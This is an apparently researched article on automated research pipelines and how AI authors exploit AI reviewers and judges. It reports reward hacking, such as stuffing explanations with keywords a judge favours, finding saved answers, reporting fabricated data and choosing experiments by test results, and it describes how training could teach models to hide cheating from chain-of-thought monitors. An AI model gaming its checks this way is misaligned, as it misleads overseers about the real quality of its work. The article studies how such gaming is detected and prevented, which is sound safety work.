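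Baumann and colleagues still accept automation for tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as finding formatting errors and invented references. Feedback on draft reviews fits the same principle, because the reviewer can reject a bad suggestion. Baumann and colleagues also think error-finding tools may help authors check their own manuscripts, but they want fewer false alarms before such tools influence reviewers, citing false-positive rates as high as 35% for current systems.

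The evidence supports these uses better than it supports automated scores. A person can check a specific objection, such as a counterexample to a lemma, more easily than a rating of 7. The rewriting experiment is a direct warning for research pipelines that use reviewer scores to choose papers or train AI authors, since they would optimize for those scores far more than a single rewrite does.

Even error-finding tools can become less useful for judging quality. If authors revise a paper until a tool finds no more faults, a conference that later runs the same tool on it will learn little from a clean report.

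## Research pipelines that select work by automated review

A conference reviewer judges a finished paper, but in an automated research pipeline, models may also decide which ideas to test, which experiments to continue and which results to report. Each of these decisions is a form of best-of-n selection, so mistakes in the models' judgment can add up before anyone reads the paper.

### From an idea to a reviewed paper

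The company Sakana AI and its academic collaborators built one of the first complete pipelines, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024). The first version extended code templates that people had written. A second version writes its own code and runs many experiments in parallel. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

1. A model proposes ideas within a given field and searches the literature for similar work.
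2. The system writes and runs code in four stages, which are a basic working version, tuning, the main experiments and *ablations* (experiments that change one component to see how much it matters). Each stage grows a tree, in which every new experiment repairs or refines an earlier one.
3. A model writes the paper from the results and plots, then revises it.
4. An automated reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews, and a model acting as the area chair combines them into a verdict.

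Models make a selection at five points.

| Point in the pipeline | What a model judges | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Similarity to published work | Discards ideas that are too similar |
| Plots | Faults such as missing labels or misleading axes | Marks the experiment as faulty |
| Next experiment | Results, training curves and plots | Chooses which working experiment to refine |
| End of a stage | All the experiments at the tips of the tree | Keeps one as the start of the next stage |
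| Finished paper | Soundness, presentation and contribution | Accepts or rejects the paper |

The choice at the end of each stage probably matters most, because the system then abandons every other line of work. During the search, a model also examines each experiment and suggests improvements. Its prompt includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor because we'll take care of that later." The system does rerun experiments with different random seeds, which can reveal that a result was lucky but doesn't bring back the alternatives it displaced.

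*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a newer pipeline that uses a reviewer during the research. The system first explores a dataset without review, then turns the reviewer on when it tests specific hypotheses. At the start of each run, a model writes the reviewer's instructions to suit the task, for example by emphasizing causal rigour in a study of disease. A reviewer with such instructions may catch faults that a general reviewer would overlook, but it may also ignore whatever the instructions leave out, as happened with the medical rubrics that gave little weight to avoiding errors.

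### What human reviewers thought of the papers

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from the second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organizers' consent. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and its reviewers knew that some came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The team withdrew it, as agreed in advance, but the organizers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two did not qualify for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team's own reviewers thought that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

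People also helped to select these papers by picking the most promising outputs at each stage and checking that the ideas suited the workshop, the code worked as intended and the formatting was correct. Yamada and colleagues point out that the pipeline would have produced the same three papers without this help, along with others and at greater cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that an AI system wrote an acceptable paper. But the success rate of one in three reflects human selection as well as the pipeline, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the pipeline's typical paper.

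The automated reviewer matches human reviewers on one summary measure but is more likely to accept papers. The team tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, after the end of the model's training data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on papers the conference accepted and on those it rejected, was 66%. This equals the agreement between two human committees that judged the same set of papers as each other in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large conference. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. In the NeurIPS experiment, one committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other had rejected and rejected 52% of those the other had accepted.

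This difference matters when good papers are rare. If 10 of 100 generated papers deserve acceptance, a reviewer with the automated reviewer's error rates would accept about 8 of those 10 and 47 of the other 90, while a human committee would accept about 5 and 15. Both have an AUC of 0.65, so the automated reviewer seems more lenient rather than worse at telling good papers from bad, and a stricter cut-off could reduce its false acceptances. These figures come from conference submissions, and the error rates may differ for papers that an AI pipeline has already selected.

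Yamada and colleagues also report that paper quality rises when the pipeline uses newer models or runs more experiments. Both findings rely on the automated reviewer's scores. Since a model can raise a reviewer's score by rewriting a paper without new experiments, the higher scores could reflect better research, better prose or both. Extra experiments also give the selecting models more chances to pick something that merely looks good. Human experts would have to score a sample of papers from old and new models to settle this.

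### Training an author on a reviewer's scores

The AI Scientist uses reviews without changing the author model's weights. *CycleResearcher* (2024) trains the author model on them, which is the most direct use of a paper reviewer as a training target. One model, CycleReviewer, learns to imitate human reviewers' scores. A second model, CycleResearcher, writes papers and is trained repeatedly with CycleReviewer as its reward model.

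*CycleResearcher* reports evaluations by people as well as by models. Testing an AI author after training can show whether its papers are good, but not whether the reviewer's scores and the papers' quality diverged during training. To find that out, experts would have to score papers from several points in training without knowing the order. No such comparison seems to have been published for a model that writes research papers. Checking only early in training would not be enough, because the fake refusals that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge appeared only late.

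Later work has concentrated on the reviewer. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes ReviewRL (2025) as an extension of CycleResearcher, but ReviewRL uses reinforcement learning to improve reviews and make ratings more consistent. Remor (2025) rewards a reviewer for criticism, relevance and useful suggestions. Better reviewers could provide safer rewards for AI authors, although a reviewer trained this way could also learn to exploit its own reward.

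### Choosing results by their test scores

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how such pipelines choose what to report. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four faults. Each system had to train models to recognize a hidden rule in a sequence of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The researchers invented the task so that neither system could have seen it in its training data.

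The first was a preference for easy benchmarks. Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, knowing only their coded names and the best previous result on each. Agent Laboratory chose the first four listed in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When Luo and colleagues removed the previous results, that share fell to 18.0%, about what choosing evenly across the levels would give.

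The second was *data leakage*, in which information from the test data enters training. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method without leakage would score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test data for training. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. A reviewer who read only the paper could mistake such a result for a breakthrough.

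The third was choosing whichever measure of success made the results look best. Luo and colleagues supplied two equally valid measures and added errors to the test labels that lowered scores on one more than the other. They found no sign that either system favoured the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's reporting instead depended on which measure the instructions listed first. It reported only one of the measures in all 20 runs when that measure came first, but usually reported both when the other did.

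The fourth fault was choosing among experiments by their test results. Suppose a system tests 20 methods on 1,000 examples each, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 70%. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. Reporting only that method makes it look better than the others. This is regressional Goodhart, and researchers normally avoid it by choosing a method on separate validation data and using the test data once, at the end.

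To see whether the systems follow this practice, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked by their training and validation results. In the original sets, the test results followed the same ranking. In the altered sets, they reversed the test results and changed nothing else. They showed each set ten times to the part of the system that picks the best experiment.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, altered | The AI Scientist, original | The AI Scientist, altered |
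|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

When test results were reversed to conflict with validation results, The AI Scientist's judge chose the worst experiment almost half the time. This shows that test results influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how much the systems exaggerate in practice, because good validation results usually go with good test results in ordinary research. Developers could prevent this particular fault by hiding the test results until the system has made its selection.

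### An auditor with logs and code

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a model could detect these faults. For each fault, their auditor, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, examined 200 projects, half of which contained the fault. They gave it either the finished paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of every experiment.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
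|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did little better than chance when it was given only the paper, even though its instructions described the fault it had to find. A reviewer that scores finished papers would therefore have trouble selecting against these faults.

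Logs and code helped the auditor a great deal, but it still wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound projects while catching 78.3% of the faulty ones. If 10 projects in 100 were faulty, it would flag about 8 of them and 27 sound ones. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of logs from that of code. Data leakage and misuse of measures were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers planted examples by hand. To create leakage, they added the test data to the training set in the code and changed the logs to match. The planted leakage may have been easier to find than a fault that arises naturally, and the auditor improved most at detecting leakage.

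### Self-improving agents in commercial use

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar selection process outside research. One model repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions, and the system kept the versions that scored best. The work was mostly contract and compliance review, with some code quality assessment. The loops ran for months in commercial use, long enough for weaknesses to appear that a short experiment might miss.

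In one contract task, the agent had to flag a problem and explain it, and a judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The rewriting model exploited the judge without changing any model's weights. It found that the judge favoured certain keywords and told the agent to put them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems.

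Other gains came from faults in the software around the judge. One rewrite deleted the judge's scoring guide, so the judge stopped giving scores and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Since human scores were often near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken instructions. In another case, agents passed all 47 tests by finding saved answers on the computer, but passed only 68.1% without access to those files. One test's answer key contained a mistake that an agent solving the problem itself would not reproduce, so passing that test revealed the cheating. Wahi now adds such tests deliberately.

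The code-quality judge also did better on its tuning data than on the full set. It gave exactly the same score as human engineers on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but matched the reference scores on only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched about 41% of the rest. This suggests overfitting, but human engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so some of the mismatches could be due to that model's errors.

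Rewriting the judge's scoring guide four times did not help. Asking the judge for its explanation before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, or five more of the 54 directories.

As a remedy, Wahi lets fixed rules overrule a model's approval and reruns the tests after each change, undoing any change that lowers the pass rate. Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards stopped 13 changes. A model had approved six of those, but they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

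However, neither a rerun nor held-out cases can catch a trick that raises the score when the same judge marks the tests. In the largest contract task, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The similar gains are good evidence that the agent had not memorized the first set. But a judge marked both sets, so an explanation full of keywords the judge rewards could have done equally well on either.

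Wahi's account covers one company's private systems and one family of models, and most of its figures come from single runs. It shows that these failures happen in real use, but not how often.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had human experts judge a pipeline's work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a tabular model was built to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

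The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. The experts still rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They objected to small or artificial datasets, conclusions that went far beyond the evidence, and writing that was hard to follow.

These failures occurred even though the agents' own reviewer, a model that saw only the finished PDF, never accepted a draft. Its usual verdict was "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. It raised many of the experts' objections, mixed in with minor ones, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. An outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its praise too much weight.

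Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs or code. They used the term to mean hiding or misrepresenting results to support a better story. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims in favour of negative results. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the agent in charge caught it each time.

They suggest that a reliable reviewer of this kind could be used to train better research agents. As they acknowledge, two bad papers cannot show that the reviewer is reliable, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The experts' grades are also open to some doubt, since the experts had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers.

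The effect of the reviews on the research is also unclear. Repeated criticism may have pushed the agents towards safe, narrow claims, or the agents may have been unable to do better with any feedback. The five runs that Kirgis and colleagues describe differed in the model, the amount of reasoning and the surrounding software, so they do not show how the agents would have worked without reviews. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents the same questions and budget, but removing the reviews or replacing them with comments on an unrelated paper. If the experts rated the resulting papers just as poorly, weak ability would be the more likely explanation. Other case reports without a comparison run leave the same question open.

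Some automated research pipelines score a measured outcome instead of relying on a reviewer's judgment. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, including the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher (2026), whose agents look for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision. The agents are scored on how well the resulting model performs, and the project reports that they beat a limited human baseline. An agent can't raise this kind of score by writing a more persuasive paper, but it may still raise it by finding saved answers or picking the luckiest of many test results.

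Measuring outcomes also requires a question with a numerical answer. The question about unfamiliar data comes close, since researchers could count how often a detector flags a real change. Somebody would still have to choose the test data, and the agents' choice of data was one of the experts' main complaints.

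## Detecting exploitation where correctness cannot be checked

Most proofs, essays and research papers have no numerical outcome to measure, so a developer who trains an author on a critic's approval has to look for indirect signs of exploitation. These signs are hard to distinguish from those of real improvement, which also raises approval and changes the author's outputs.

| Signal | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
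|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a held-out critic | A critic that has no effect on the reward | Both critics can miss the same error |
| Drift in length, style or the critic's reasoning | Saved outputs and critiques | Real learning also changes style |
| Planted errors | Faults with known locations | The author's own errors may be different |
| Changes inside the author | Access to weights and gradients | Some exploits may leave no trace |
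| Blind expert audit | Hundreds of expert readings | Experts can miss subtle errors |

### A second critic and the question it answers

The easiest check is to score some of the author's outputs with a second critic that isn't used in training. If the training critic's approval rises from 40% to 80% while the second critic's stays at 40%, the author has probably learned something that raises only the training critic's approval. Bukharin and colleagues found that once an author had learned to exploit one of two reward models, outputs on which the models disagreed tended to be low quality. Agreement is less informative, because an exploit that works on both critics raises both scores, as the fake refusals did with the gold judge.

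A second critic can also fail because the developer asks it the wrong question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies explanations that language models write for people whose requests a rule system has denied. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States, but its assets exceed the limit and it owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies it. The model's explanation mentions only the assets. That reason is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the system will reject it again.

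Arunkumar V calls an explanation valid if some change to the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, would reverse the decision. When several rules each deny a request, an explanation that names one true reason is valid only if that reason shares a fact with all the others. Because the rules were available as code, Arunkumar V could calculate validity exactly. Three judges then rated 2,800 explanations that 20 models had written for denials with more than one reason. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the reasons were correct and, separately, whether acting on the explanation would work.

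| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUC for validity, correctness rating | AUC for validity, outcome rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When asked about correctness, all three judges approved of nearly every explanation, and their ratings barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones. Most explanations did name a true reason, so many of the high ratings were deserved, but the ratings were hardly better at identifying which ones did (AUC 0.54 to 0.56). A developer who trained an author on one of these judges and monitored it with another, asking both about correctness, would probably see high approval from both and no warning.

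Asking about the outcome worked very well for two of the judges. For a program, the equivalent might be to ask what it returns for a particular input instead of whether the code looks right. However, the exact calculation revealed that Qwen3.8-27B was too weak for the outcome question, and a developer without an answer key would not have that calculation. The explanations also had not been trained to score well with these judges, so the AUC of 0.97 might fall if they were.

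### Drift in the outputs

Some exploits show up in simple statistics such as response length. Zhao and colleagues' author shrank its answers to bare opening phrases, and the unopposed judge in the Google DeepMind experiment began writing much shorter responses. Developers can track such changes very easily, and a sudden change is a good reason to read some outputs.

Each statistic works for only some exploits. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of recognizing exploitative outputs in three settings. When the exploit was padding, length had an AUC of 0.79. Simple rules for the other two settings, excessive refusals and a synthetic reward-model experiment, reached only 0.63 and 0.58. Length would also have been nearly useless on the GSM8K word problems where accepted wrong answers were no longer than rejected ones.

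Drift can also be harmless, as when an author learns to check its work and so writes longer solutions. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory study with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and one random seed, describes an attempt to distinguish harmless drift from exploitation. Its method estimated how well a new author would do by reweighting logs of an older one. The method failed for every author confirmed to be exploiting the reward, because the logs contained too little of the new behaviour. A second signal from the logs helped to separate harmless changes from exploitation, but the study is too small to show whether this would work elsewhere.

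A research agent's action log gives more direct evidence of exploitation than its writing style does. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) recommends monitoring the agent during its run for access to evaluation data and changes to scoring code.

### Reconstructing what training rewarded

*IR³* also describes a more systematic way to study drift. The method compares the AI author's outputs before and after training and infers a reward that would explain the change. It does not need access to the original reward.

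1. For each prompt, collect one response from the trained author and several from the starting author. The default is four.
2. Train a separate network to give the trained author's response the highest score in each set.
3. Split the network's internal representation into many features, only a few of which are active for any one response. Each response's score is then approximately a sum of contributions from its active features.
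4. Collect some known exploits. Flag every feature that raises their scores by much more than usual, with two standard deviations as the cut-off.
5. Add up the flagged features' contributions to a new response. A large total suggests exploitation.

The contrast in step 2 recovers a log ratio of probabilities. If training makes padded answers 20 times more likely and doesn't change the probability of plain ones, an ideal network will score the padded answers log 20, or about 3, higher than the plain ones.

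Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on AI authors trained with five known reward models. Its rank correlation with the real reward was 0.81 to 0.89. In the padding experiment, the flagged features corresponded to wordiness, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like filler. The total from step 5 identified exploits with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 in the three settings, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. Further training that penalized the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

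IR³ runs only after training, when the developer has already spent the compute on an author that may be bad. It also needs about 100 to 500 known exploits, so it is poorly suited to finding new kinds. It may also miss subtle errors, because its scoring network performed best at around 100 million parameters, which is enough to recognize padding but probably not to distinguish a sound proof from one with a small gap. If training made both kinds of proof more likely, the reconstructed reward might treat them as the same improvement.

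### Planted errors

A developer can create a small answer key by inserting known faults into outputs, then count how many the critic misses, as in the test of the AAAI-26 review system. This measures the false-positive rate directly, at least for those faults.

When repeating the test, the developer should plant new faults in the current author's outputs rather than reuse a fixed set of documents. A frozen critic gives the same verdicts on the same documents throughout training, apart from random variation, even if the author has learned to fool it completely. Planting a false step in a recent proof, for example, leaves the author's current tone, formatting and any invented endorsements in place. If the critic accepted 20% of such proofs at the start and 60% later, the change in how the author writes would be the likely cause.

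Planted faults can still be easier to notice than the author's own. A language model asked to damage a proof may change a sign or drop a condition, while a trained author may have learned to make mistakes that fit the rest of the proof. Catching planted faults is therefore only weak evidence that the critic catches the author's own.

Researchers can also plant opportunities to cheat. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 1,200 programming problems for its 2026 work on early signs of reward hacking. Each has a checker with one deliberate flaw and a secure checker without it. One flawed checker, for instance, skips all its tests if the program contains a certain phrase. A program that passes the flawed checker and fails the secure one has exploited the flaw, so nobody has to judge the author's intentions.

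An author that ignores such traps might exploit the real critic in another way. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting authors to exploit the problems through reinforcement learning was unexpectedly hard, perhaps because Qwen3 models that learned to exploit one problem tended not to exploit others.

### Gradient norms

Developers can also look at the training updates. The *gradient* gives the direction in which changing the author's weights would raise the reward fastest, and its *norm* measures how much a small change in that direction would raise the reward.

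Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect steep changes in a critic's scores to errors in the critic. If true quality changes only gradually, a critic that gives very different scores to two nearly identical outputs must be wrong about at least one of them. An author that depends on a narrow peak in the critic's scores is therefore more suspect than one that depends on a broad plateau.

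They derive a lower bound on the resulting error. Let P be the share of pairs of the author's outputs that lie within a distance δ of each other but have scores more than K apart. Let L be the fastest rate at which true quality can change, and σ the logistic function. When K is greater than Lδ, the critic's extra loss in predicting which output people would prefer is at least

2[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² × P.

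With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the bound is about 0.013, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. The bound is therefore a reason for concern about steep rewards, but it does not show that the errors are large. The argument linking the author's weights to these pairs also assumes that outputs are continuous, but text is discrete.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 authors on GSM8K, using as the reward a score from 1 to 5 from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the true answers. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply, while the accuracy of the smaller author peaked early and then fell. It had begun filling its answers with brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient norm rose as the exploitation began.

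They then subtracted a multiple of the squared norm from the training objective, which discourages the author from settling on steep peaks. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems.

| Training | 0.5B author | 1.5B author |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge's score, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge's score, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge's score, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
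| Fixed rule using the answer key, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

The gradient penalty recovered much of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of the fixed rule. The figures for the smaller author are averages over three runs.

The norm is harder to interpret as a monitoring signal. In a separate experiment on summaries, the norm and the critic's errors fell together late in each stage of training, as the theory predicts. But the norm also spiked at the start of each stage, when the reward was rising quickly, so a rise does not prove exploitation. A low value does not rule out exploitation either. A group of equal scores gives GRPO no learning signal, so the norm could fall again once every answer uses the same successful trick.

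Ackermann and colleagues warn that the critic's scores might also have broad plateaus where they are wrong. The penalty could then push an author towards exploitation while the norm stayed low and gave no warning. They didn't observe this, but a critic that accepts a certain false argument however the author words it might have such a plateau. The author's activations are another possible source of evidence, although Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on authors trained for approval.

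### Warnings before exploits are common

Ideally, a developer would learn of a problem while exploits are still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of such rare exploits by making the author more likely to produce them, then correcting the estimate for that increase.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the author on exploitative programs, without any reasoning. This copy is the *donor*.
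2. Let the donor reason before writing programs, and save the openings of its reasoning.
3. Have the original author continue from these openings, and count the exploits.
4. Weight each exploit by the probability that the author would write the opening itself, divided by the probability that the donor would.

If the author would write a given opening once in a million attempts and the donor would write it once in ten, each exploit that follows that opening counts as 0.00001 of an exploit.

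At the earliest checkpoint, the author exploited about 3 problems in 10,000, but the method estimated 3 in a billion. At a later checkpoint, the estimate was 1.4, which is impossible for a probability. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their values. Over just the first three checkpoints, it perfectly separated the six cases in which exploits later became common from the ten in which they did not. With two checkpoints, the AUC was 0.90.

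This result is less impressive than it looks because the method mostly had to identify which model had been taught to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned the author on other exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI acknowledges that predicting the outcome of a real training run would be much harder.

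The failed estimates also suggest that a monitor looking for stated intentions in an author's reasoning could miss the period when exploits begin to spread. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning for 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, this was true of only 16.7% of 192 exploits. Many of the first exploits seem to have been accidents of ordinary problem-solving.

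*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports another early warning, a score based on probing whether the author has adopted the flawed reward as its own aim. Authors that exploited the reward in fewer than 5% of attempts but had high scores averaged 37% after 20 more steps. Authors that exploited it in 15% to 30% of attempts but had low scores averaged 25%. An author's current rate of exploitation can therefore be a poor predictor of its rate soon afterward.

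The starting rate of exploitation can also be misleading. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Some AI authors that exploited the loopholes more often at the start took longer to reach a 50% exploitation rate. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. This suggests that audits of exposure, which worked well for planted patterns in mathematics, may need adjusting for each training setup.

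Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter author. It predicted the median time to widespread exploitation for a 4-billion-parameter author with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger author. But fitting the simulator requires knowing which attempts were exploits, and a developer would not have that data for proofs or papers whose errors nobody can recognize.

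### Blind expert audits

Experts can look for errors that no automated signal was designed to detect. In a blind audit, a developer samples outputs that the critic accepted, some written before the author was trained and some after. Experts grade them in random order without knowing which version of the author wrote each one or how the critic scored it. Both versions should work on the same problems, because otherwise a difference in difficulty could look like a difference in quality.

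The number of outputs depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of accepted outputs that are flawed before and after training. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, experts must read about 200 outputs from before training and 200 from after, since 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196. Detecting smaller changes requires reading many more.

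| Flawed outputs before | Flawed outputs after | Readings per group | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 60 | 120 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 | 400 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 | 1,360 |

At two hours per output, the middle row takes 800 hours of expert time, or 20 full-time weeks for one person. A developer might pay for this before releasing a model, but would hardly do so after every hundred training steps. Frequent audits also raise false alarms. If nothing has changed, ten independent comparisons at the 5% level still have a 40% chance of producing at least one positive result.

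The formula assumes that experts recognize every flaw. If they find only half, a rise from 10% to 20% looks like a rise from 5% to 10%, and each group needs about 430 outputs. The problem is worse if training makes flaws harder to see. Experts who find 80% of the flaws before training and 40% after will report 8% both times, even though the true rate has doubled, and a larger sample will not help. Wen and colleagues' raters made more mistakes on trained outputs largely for this reason, and some obfuscated arguments may have flaws that no reader can find.

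To check for this, a developer could plant errors in some of the audited outputs and measure how many the experts catch in each group. Two experts could also read the same outputs to show how often they disagree, although both may miss the same flaw. Auditing a separate sample of rejected outputs would reveal whether the critic had started to penalize good work, which an audit of accepted outputs cannot show.

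*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole. The number of runs matters because 200 outputs from one trained author are evidence about that author only. Another run with the same settings might produce a different exploit or none.

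There seems to be no published blind audit of this kind for an author trained on a critic's reviews of open-ended work. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a related exercise in which four human teams investigated a model that developers had trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal this. The teams were looking for a hidden objective in one model rather than estimating how many of its accepted outputs were wrong.

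Outside auditors also need checkpoints, or saved versions, of the author from before and after training. Four organizations are to get access to checkpoints at OpenAI under agreements signed in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can obtain checkpoints and training data when an assessment requires them, and one of the four, Goodfire, will monitor training runs using models' internal activity.

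### Why rewarding a signal spoils it

Developers who have a signal that detects exploitation may want to add it to the reward. The author can then raise its reward by exploiting the critic less, or by exploiting it in ways the signal misses.

For example, suppose 50 of an author's 100 outputs exploit the critic, and a detector flags 40 of these and no others. If the developer discards the flagged outputs, 60 remain, and the exploitative share falls from 50% to 17% (10 of 60). If the developer instead penalizes flagged outputs during training, the author might replace the 40 detectable exploits with forms the detector misses. The detector would then flag nothing, although half of the outputs would still be exploitative. It would also flag nothing if training had removed all the exploits.

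The concern applies strongly to an author's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model is easier to monitor if it states its intention to cheat there. A grader that penalizes such statements could teach the author to omit them and still cheat. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses some recent OpenAI models whose graders had seen the chain of thought by mistake during training, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

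A penalty can still be worthwhile. The gradient penalty greatly improved accuracy on GSM8K, which the researchers could measure with an answer key. Without a key, a developer who used the penalty could no longer treat a low gradient norm as independent evidence that the author was behaving well, and would need another signal.

Using a signal to choose between training runs can also weaken it as a test for exploitation, though much less than training on it does. A developer who tries 20 settings and keeps the run where two critics disagree least will tend to favour runs whose exploits fool both. Experts' marks can also become a weaker test if they are added to the critic's training data, so the next audit needs new outputs and preferably new experts. Expert audits are partly protected because no developer can afford to have experts mark every output in a training run.
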